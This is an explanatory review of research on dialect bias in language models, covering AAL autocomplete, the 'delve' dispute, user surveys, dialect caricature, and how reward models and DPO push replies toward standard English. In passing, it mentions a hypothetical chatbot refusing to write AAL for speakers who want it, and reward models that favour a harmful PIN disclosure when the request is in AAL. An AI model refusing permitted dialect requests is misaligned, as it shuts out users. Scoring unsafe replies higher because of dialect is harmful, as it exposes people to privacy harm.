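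### Finishing an AAL speaker's sentence

Autocomplete raises a different problem, because users send the model's words as their own. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models tested in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The researchers ran such tests on 17,479 AAL tweets and their standard English translations by Google's Gemini. The preference for standard English was strongest in sentences with features such as negative concord ("ain't nobody").

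"Correct" is a strong word for this behavior, because the main tests compared how the models scored two ready-made endings and did not ask them to edit anyone's writing. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, chose almost evenly between the endings whatever came before them, so it seems to have been insensitive to dialect rather than correcting it.

The study also found evidence of misunderstanding. The models labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and in 13% to 48% of cases the label depended on whether the tweet was in AAL or standard English. Those figures exclude tweets that a model labeled differently after translation into standard English and back. The two models with the highest rates also often gave different labels to two AAL versions of the same tweet, so their rates partly reflect general unreliability.

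### Standard English as the neutral choice

Smith and colleagues argue that even correct and courteous replies in standard English can imply that some varieties of English are better than others. A chatbot that answers everyone in standard American English presents that variety as neutral and suitable for any purpose, and the others as departures from it. The researchers expect this to affect what people believe about language, since people tend to trust automated systems too much. They add that speakers who get worse answers in their own variety have a reason to stop using it with machines, a switch they call "digital code switching".

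The point about worse answers has better support. ReDial found that models give worse answers to questions asked in AAL, and users who notice this will probably adapt. We don't yet know whether standard English replies lead anyone to think less of other varieties. Smith and colleagues draw on classroom research, but teachers also grade and correct their pupils' language, whereas a chatbot usually does so only on request.

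They also acknowledge that a shared standard has its uses. The alternatives have drawbacks too. A chatbot that refuses to write AAL shuts out speakers who want it, while one that writes AAL for anybody makes it easier for outsiders to pose as Black people online, as Russian misinformation accounts have done. Such a chatbot can also hide where the language came from. For example, a popular "Gen Z Translator" for ChatGPT often produces AAL and presents it as Gen Z slang.

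A few large companies currently decide how models behave. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behavior is correct for every user, and that the more important question is who decides.

### The dispute over "delve"

In April 2024 Paul Graham, an American investor, wrote on X that he took the word "delve" in an email he had received as a sign that ChatGPT had written the message. The post drew more than 17 million views and an angry response from Nigerians and others, many of whom had learned such words at school. One recalled that teachers had flogged pupils for using the vernacular. Alex Hern then argued in *The Guardian* that "delve" is common in Nigerian business English, and that African workers had passed it on to ChatGPT while helping to train it.

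Ugwuanyi, who works on World Englishes, the study of English as people use it around the world, checked Hern's explanation against a large collection of online news. "Delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words each year from 2018 to 2022, then 4.7 times in 2023. It was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and Nigeria did not rank near the top. This counts against Hern's explanation but doesn't rule it out, because Hern was writing about business English rather than news.

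The dispute is unusual because the disputed word belongs to formal standard English, which Wikipedia-based quality filters tend to favor. Graham's critics had learned that English at school and still came under suspicion for using it, much as Flores and Rosa describe happening in American classrooms.

Ugwuanyi also discusses what the linguist Christian Mair calls the "standardisation paradox", the idea that AI may make English both more uniform and more varied. Models push users toward one standard, but they also learn from forum posts and video transcripts in many Englishes, and from workers in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria who label data and rate replies.

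So far the evidence for uniformity is much stronger. Fleisig and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 never introduced a feature of the eight nonstandard varieties that the sender hadn't already used. Ugwuanyi concedes that the labelers' own English may not have had much influence yet, and cites a study in which labelers felt constrained by quality rules based on Western norms.

### What Black Americans asked for

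In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in situations such as customer service, email and text messages. Participants could choose standard English, AAL, automatic detection of the user's variety, a user-controlled switch, or no preference. Standard English and the switch were the most popular answers overall. Participants leaned toward standard English for email and were more open to automatic detection in text messages.

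This resembles how many AAL speakers already divide their language between work and home. The survey can't separate what participants like from what they have learned from employers and landlords who penalize AAL. Of the 104 participants, 81 had attended at least some college.

*Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) compared how AAL speakers rate chatbots that use AAL and standard English. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's lines in 100 machine-written conversations with characters such as doctors and teachers, using light, medium or heavy AAL. AAL speakers then rated the chatbots for qualities such as warmth, trustworthiness and suitability for the role. They often rated the AAL chatbots lower than the standard English one in writing, but in speech they favored a chatbot with an African American voice and subtle AAL features.

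The models rewrote only the chatbot's side of each conversation, so the user writes in standard English and the chatbot answers in AAL. That could seem presumptuous even to someone who would welcome an AAL reply to an AAL question. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using AAL unprompted than against using it with users who write in it.

Neither study is a reason for developers to accept models that misread AAL, because even users who want replies in standard English need the model to understand their questions.

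### How imitation becomes caricature

Asking a model to write in a dialect can make its replies worse. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the sender's dialect and tone, ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and ratings for understanding fell by 6%. Under the same instruction, GPT-4's replies scored higher than GPT-3.5's for understanding, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. That increase was largest for standard American and British English, at 39%, so GPT-4 seems to have exaggerated every group's style. One Singaporean rater called an exaggerated reply "slightly cringeworthy".

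Sandoval and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion with newer models, which they gave a few examples of real AAL. The models continued passages from interviews with Black Americans and from a collection of AAL tweets. Black American raters then scored how much they agreed that each continuation contained AAL features and that it sounded like mockery, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They did not know who or what had written the continuations.

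| Writer | AAL features, interviews | Mocking, interviews | AAL features, tweets | Mocking, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.18 | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.18 | −0.57 | 0.99 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | −0.46 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | −0.74 | 0.66 | −0.20 |

Sandoval and colleagues judge the models' AAL about as authentic as the human text. On average, the raters did not find the models' text mocking, except for Llama's tweets. But all three models scored higher for AAL features than the people they were imitating, which brings the imitation closer to caricature. The difference for Mixtral's interviews could be due to chance.

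Real speakers use most features only some of the time. At the 27% rate that Toya Wyatt found for young children before adjectives, the chance of leaving out the copula in five such sentences running, if each choice were independent, would be

$$0.27^5\approx 0.0014$$

or about 1 in 700. A model that treats the missing copula as a rule to apply everywhere will do it every time. Each sentence is grammatical AAL, but hardly anyone talks like that.

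Spelling adds to the effect. Finch and colleagues found that respelled pronunciations were the most common AAL feature in their chatbots' writing, with more than three per reply at the heavy setting. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, a rater strongly agreed that a Mixtral continuation containing "mah grades" and ending with "ya dig?" sounded like mockery. Everyone has an accent, but spelling "my" as "mah" draws attention to it. Speech can convey an accent without odd spellings, which may be why Finch and colleagues' raters liked AAL better in speech than in writing.

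Models also change the subject to fit the stereotype. Llama continued an interviewee's remark about a rental house with a speech about tough neighborhoods and building an empire. Ugwuanyi describes a similar failure. When asked to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English, ChatGPT drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin. Few Nigerian academics would write an abstract that way.

More precise control over a model's style may help. The researchers behind *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* recorded the numbers that a model computes internally for thousands of real AAL tweets and for their standard translations. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, $\hat v_l$, for each layer $l$ of the model. They then nudged the model's internal state, $h_l$, in that direction as it wrote:

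$$h'_l=h_l+\beta\,w_l\,\hat v_l$$

Here $\beta$ sets the overall strength and $w_l$ gives more weight to layers with more influence on the choice of dialect. Three AAL speakers compared ordinary and adjusted continuations of 200 AAL passages without knowing which was which. They flagged 35.2% of the ordinary continuations as exaggerated and 5.1% of the adjusted ones. All three belonged to the research team, so an independent test would be useful. The direction comes from tweets that people wrote, so it may move a model away from stock imitations of AAL as well as from standard English.

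## Where in training the preference for standard English arises

A chatbot that answers African American Language (AAL) in standard English could have learned to do this at several stages of training. Its pretraining corpus contained far more standard English than AAL, the sample replies it later imitated were probably standard too, and the people who compared its drafts may have preferred standard ones. Researchers have measured models at each stage. Post-training shifts replies to all users towards standard English, but parts of the preference already exist in base models.

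### How a base model becomes an assistant

A base model only continues text. Given the question "Why is the sky blue?", it may add four more questions, as if continuing a school worksheet. To get answers instead, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests with good replies and train the model to give each word of those replies a higher probability. This is still next-word prediction, but on a far smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. If nearly all the sample replies are in standard English, the model sees hardly any examples of replies in other varieties.

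The next stage relies on comparisons. People, or sometimes another model, read two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict the choices:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A reply that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time.

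The assistant then writes replies of its own, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty stops the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this process approximates for a request $x$ and a reply $y$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

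Here $\pi$ is the probability of the reply, $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a model starts out 50 times as likely to give an answer in standard English as the same answer in AAL. With $\beta=1$, the AAL version would need a score 3.9 points higher (the natural logarithm of 50) to become equally likely. A reward model that scored both versions equally would leave the 50-to-1 preference unchanged.

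Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The logarithm of the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one acts as that reply's reward. In one more stage used for some recent models, a program checks answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and rewards the correct ones.

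### Reward models that mark AAL down

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse reply. They used rules to convert the requests and replies into African American Language (AAL), changing the grammar and spelling. All 17 models picked the better reply less often in AAL. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, averaged 4, and was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly favored a refusal when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favored the reply "1234" when it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

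Every model also scored the standard version of a reply higher than the AAL version, by an average of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The dialect of the request made little difference. Averaged over the 17 models, the gap was 0.62 standard deviations after a standard request and 0.57 after one in AAL. Training an assistant with one of these reward models would therefore push it towards standard English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

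The rule-based translations are a weakness of the study. AAL-speaking students had earlier rated text with the respellings only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets. On these, six models favored standard English, nine favored AAL and two showed no clear preference. This test is also flawed, because reward models normally take a request as part of their input and the tweets came without one. But the contrast suggests that some of the penalty on translated text was for clumsy wording, and the study had no equally clumsy standard English for comparison.

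Mire and colleagues suggest that the lower accuracy is partly due to how little AAL the training comparisons contain. Their study can't separate this cause from the influence of the pretrained language models that developers use to build reward models.

### What a reward model inherits

Christian and colleagues studied this inheritance directly, though with values such as freedom and love rather than dialect. They describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, starting from different language models. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

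Across ten reward models and 54 wordings of the same question, the models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, before any preference training.

The team then trained its own reward models from each family on identical data. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking. The Llama and Gemma models came close together only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point.

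Christian and colleagues' results are good evidence that preferences from before reward training can survive it. The results don't show where in pretraining those preferences come from, because Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in training text. The researchers write that their results have significant implications for filtering pretraining data, but they did not compare models that differed only in a filter.

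### Tokens, losses and gradients

*The Dialect Tax*, by Elle, a computer scientist at Oxford, mostly uses a revised version of ReDial, a set of reasoning problems written in AAL and standard English.

One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the tokenizer, which splits text into the words and word pieces, called tokens, that a model processes. A tokenizer might store "building" as a single token but split "buildin'" into three. On average, AAL tweets took 0.07 more tokens per word than their standard versions. To remove this difference, Elle fed the problems to nine assistants one character at a time. If the splitting of AAL words caused the errors, the gap should have shrunk. It narrowed in four models and widened in five. However, all nine had been trained on ordinary tokens, so uneven splitting during training could still have contributed to the gap.

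The gap was also present in base models. Nine of them had a loss about 0.56 nats per token higher on the AAL problems, which corresponds to about 75% higher perplexity ($e^{0.56}\approx 1.75$).

Unfamiliar spelling alone can produce a gap of that size. By a slightly different measure, AAL raised perplexity on these problems by 65%, and inserting random characters into the standard versions at a rate of 5% raised it by 58%. But AAL lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while random typos and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. ReDial's AAL versions are chattier, which may explain some of the difference.

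Elle also compared gradients. A text's gradient is the list of small changes to a model's internal numbers that would make the text more predictable. A model would learn similar things from two texts with similar gradients. A similarity of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The AAL and standard versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for pairs of unrelated problems in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard problem had about the same effect as rewriting it in AAL, with a similarity of 0.36.

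The result suggests that a model may not learn much about AAL from reading the same content in standard English. It doesn't show that dialect matters more than meaning in general, because the unrelated problems came from the same benchmark and probably shared a lot of phrasing, such as the wording of instructions, which would raise their similarity.

The reward models in the study did not consistently favor standard English or AAL. Elle gave ten of them the same correct answer after the standard and AAL versions of each problem. On average, they scored it 0.43 higher after the standard version for programming problems, but higher after the AAL version for logic (by 0.08) and planning (by 0.14). There was no clear difference for mathematics. All these effects were small relative to the spread of the scores. They don't contradict the findings of Mire and colleagues, who changed the dialect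 of the replies as well as the questions, because a reward model could penalize answers written in AAL without penalizing questions written in it.

Of two reward models from the Allen Institute, the one built on a base version of Llama favored standard English by 0.41, while the one built on the instruction-trained version of the same model favored AAL by 0.19. The preference for standard English may therefore not simply be inherited from pretraining.

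*The Dialect Tax* concludes that bias accumulates at every step, but acknowledges that it can't identify when the gap arose, since no models were trained for the study. It found differences at several points in finished models, and one early cause could have produced many of them.

### Ten models followed stage by stage

A better way to locate the change is to test the same model after each stage of its training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten lineages, meaning models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Nine of the ten came from the Allen Institute, and several share training data, so they are not ten independent tests.

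The researchers wrote 287 everyday requests and used rules to put each into six varieties. One user asks for advice about a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", and the standard version has "keeps". The researchers then measured how far replies moved towards the user's variety. They looked at every place where a feature of the variety could appear and calculated the share $D$ in which it did. For AAL, the convergence ratio is

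$$\frac{D(\text{replies to AAL})-D(\text{replies to standard})}{D(\text{AAL requests})-D(\text{standard requests})}$$

Suppose users writing in AAL use its features in 40% of the possible places and users writing in standard English use them in none. If the replies to the two groups use them in 3% and 1% of places, the replies differ by 2 percentage points and the requests by 40, so the ratio is 0.05. A ratio of 1 would mean the replies differed as much as the requests did. The researchers ignored phrases that a reply copied from the request, and for spelling and Singlish they counted features per 100 words instead.

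The table shows the ratios for one of the models, OLMo-2-7B. Singlish is the colloquial English of Singapore.

| What the user writes | Base model | After imitation | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal standard English | 0.413 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| British spelling | 0.174 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| Singlish | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AAL | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

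After preference training, the model stopped matching the style of almost all users, including those who wrote casual standard English. This stage lowered the matching ratio for informal writing in all ten lineages and for British spelling in nine. Formal requests still drew more formal replies.

The drop from the base model to the imitation-trained model is less certain, because a base model's behavior depends on the prompt. When the request was part of a transcript, the same base model's ratio for informal writing was only 0.023.

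OLMo-2-7B could still write AAL after post-training. When asked to reply in AAL, the model after DPO used AAL features at 57% of their rate in real AAL text. Without the request, it used them at under 1% of that rate.

Five commercial chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, also answered AAL in standard English, with ratios of 0.009 or less. But they often answered Nigerian Pidgin in Pidgin, with ratios between 0.116 and 0.502. Three of the five matched Pidgin more closely than they matched British spelling. A simple preference for prestigious varieties can't explain these results, which show that developers can train an assistant without making it answer every vernacular in standard English.

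### What the training updates favor

Two assistants that both answer in standard English may still have learned different things about their users. Kou and colleagues therefore measured which replies each stage of training made more likely. They took a standard reply and a version of it in the user's variety, and recorded how much the stage changed the log-probability of each per token. Writing $\Delta(x,y)$ for the change in reply $y$ to request $x$, the matching bonus for AAL is

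$$\begin{aligned}&[\Delta(\text{AAL},\text{AAL})-\Delta(\text{AAL},\text{standard})]\\&\quad-[\Delta(\text{standard},\text{AAL})-\Delta(\text{standard},\text{standard})]\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that, for a user writing in AAL, the update raises the AAL reply by 0.01 and the standard reply by 0.04, a difference of −0.03. For a user writing in standard English, it raises the AAL reply by 0.02 and the standard reply by 0.03, a difference of −0.01. The bonus is the first difference minus the second, or −0.02. The update shifts the model away from AAL replies for both users, but more for the one writing in AAL.

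In nine of the ten lineages, DPO gave AAL a negative bonus. In OLMo-2-7B, the bonus was −0.018 per token, compared with 0.002 for British spelling. Over a reply of 100 tokens, −0.018 adds up to −1.8, which cuts the relative odds of a reply in AAL to about a sixth. Users would rarely notice, because such a reply was already very unlikely.

The researchers next compared the average bonus for matching British and Australian spelling with the average for matching AAL and Singlish. After they adjusted for each reply's length and its probability before the update, the spelling bonus was larger in all ten DPO updates, by about 0.02 per token overall. It was also larger in 12 of 14 further updates, most of them in other model families such as Qwen and Mistral. The other two were inconclusive.

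Both imitation training and learning from comparisons contribute to this difference. In the two smallest OLMo-2 models, imitation training favored British and Australian spelling at least as strongly as DPO did. People also had few chances to reject AAL replies. The researchers' detectors flagged only 0.81% of the requests in OLMo-2-7B's preference data as containing AAL or Singlish, and many of those were probably false alarms. A general push towards polished prose is a more likely explanation than many individual judgments against AAL.

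### Failed predictions and the spelling problem

Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main tests and reported the ones that failed. They had expected the gap between prestigious and stigmatized ways of writing to grow most during preference training. Instead, it shrank in all ten model lineages because replies were matching everyone's writing less. In OLMo-2-7B, the gap fell from 0.230 in the base model to 0.141 after imitation training and 0.087 after DPO. They had also expected more formal replies to people writing in a vernacular, but after DPO those replies were, if anything, slightly less formal.

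The researchers' main result about updates depends on a statistical test they added after registering a different one. The registered test gave a clear result in only two of the ten lineages, and its combined estimate was 0.006 per token, with a margin of error from −0.030 to 0.041. It covered only four varieties, so it had little chance of detecting a small effect. The later test suits the question better, but choosing a test after seeing some of the data makes a false positive more likely.

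A deeper problem is that the study compares spelling with grammar. The prestigious varieties differ from American standard English mainly in spellings such as "colour", while AAL differs in grammar and in words such as "y'all". Changing "color" to "colour" leaves the rest of a sentence unchanged, so it might be easier for a model to copy, regardless of what the model has learned about prestige. Singlish particles (short words such as "lah") offer a partial check because adding one also leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In seven of the ten lineages, the bonus for these particles had the opposite sign from the bonus for British spelling. A stronger test would compare AAL grammar with British grammar, such as "the team are winning".

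### Teaching a model to match its users

If preference training discourages models from matching a user's dialect, different preference data might encourage it. Kou and colleagues retrained the smallest OLMo-2 model with extra comparisons in which an AAL or Singlish reply beat a standard English one. They predicted that matching would rise steadily with the number of extra pairs, but it did not increase at 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000. At 60,000, a third of all training pairs, the model began to match users, but it also used dialect in replies to people who wrote standard English.

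The proposed remedy, calibrated accommodation pairs, also teaches the model to limit its use of dialect features. When a user writes in dialect, a reply with about as many dialect features as the request ranks above both a standard reply and an exaggerated one with features in every sentence. When a user writes in standard English, the standard reply ranks above the exaggerated one. The control in the table is a model that received extra pairs of standard replies instead.

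| Measure | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence ratio for features left out of training | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| AAL features in replies, as a multiple of the user's rate | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Singlish features in replies, as a multiple of the user's rate | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
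| Dialect features per 100 words after a request for standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

Calibrated pairs stopped the model from imposing dialect on people who hadn't used it, but they met only two of the five goals the researchers set in advance. Replies to AAL contained about a sixth as many AAL features as the requests did. The model also didn't fully comply when users asked for standard English, which is a serious fault given how many people in Sandoval and colleagues' survey wanted that choice.

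On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the method raised the convergence ratio by only 0.017, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154. All these tests used rule-generated requests. The researchers leave it to speakers of each variety to decide whether a model should reply in it.

### Tracing the order back to the corpus

Base models already matched some varieties more than others, which is the strongest hint that pretraining plays a role. Kou and colleagues used attitude surveys to sort the varieties into three tiers, with British English at the top, Australian English in the middle, and AAL, Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English at the bottom. The rank correlation between these tiers and the convergence ratios was 0.778 in the base version of OLMo-2-7B and 0.845 after DPO. They conclude that post-training reduces matching but doesn't create the order of the varieties.

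These correlations are less informative than they look. With four varieties tied at the bottom, the highest possible value is 0.845, which means British English ranked first and Australian second. A value of 0.778 means the same two ranked highest in the opposite order. If a model ranked the six varieties at random, those two would take the top places one time in 15. They did so in nearly all the other base models tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they are also the two varieties that differ mainly in spelling.

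The base version of IBM's Granite 3.3 was the one clear exception. It matched both AAL (0.092) and Singlish (0.136) more than British spelling (0.076), and the usual order appeared only after post-training.

Results also differed when the researchers used real AAL instead of rule-based requests. On tweets that people had written in AAL, the base version of OLMo-2-7B had a convergence ratio of 0.150, not far below its 0.174 for British spelling. After DPO, its ratio for the tweets was 0.009. The tweets and the constructed requests differ in content, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and the other base models matched the tweets less. Still, the result suggests that base models can be more likely to answer AAL in AAL than the main test implies, and that post-training removes most of this tendency.

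A preference order that exists before post-training must come from the corpus or from how the model learns from it. To learn to answer AAL in AAL, a base model needs pages on which AAL speakers reply to one another, like the basketball thread. It would answer in AAL less often if a quality filter deleted such threads, or if the web contained few of them. British spelling is common in newspapers and on government sites, which are plentiful on the web and which filters tend to keep, so filtering and scarcity would each produce the same order.

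Researchers could separate the two by comparing base models trained on differently filtered versions of the same crawl. Kou and colleagues have released their requests and feature detectors, so others could run this test on the DataDecide models.
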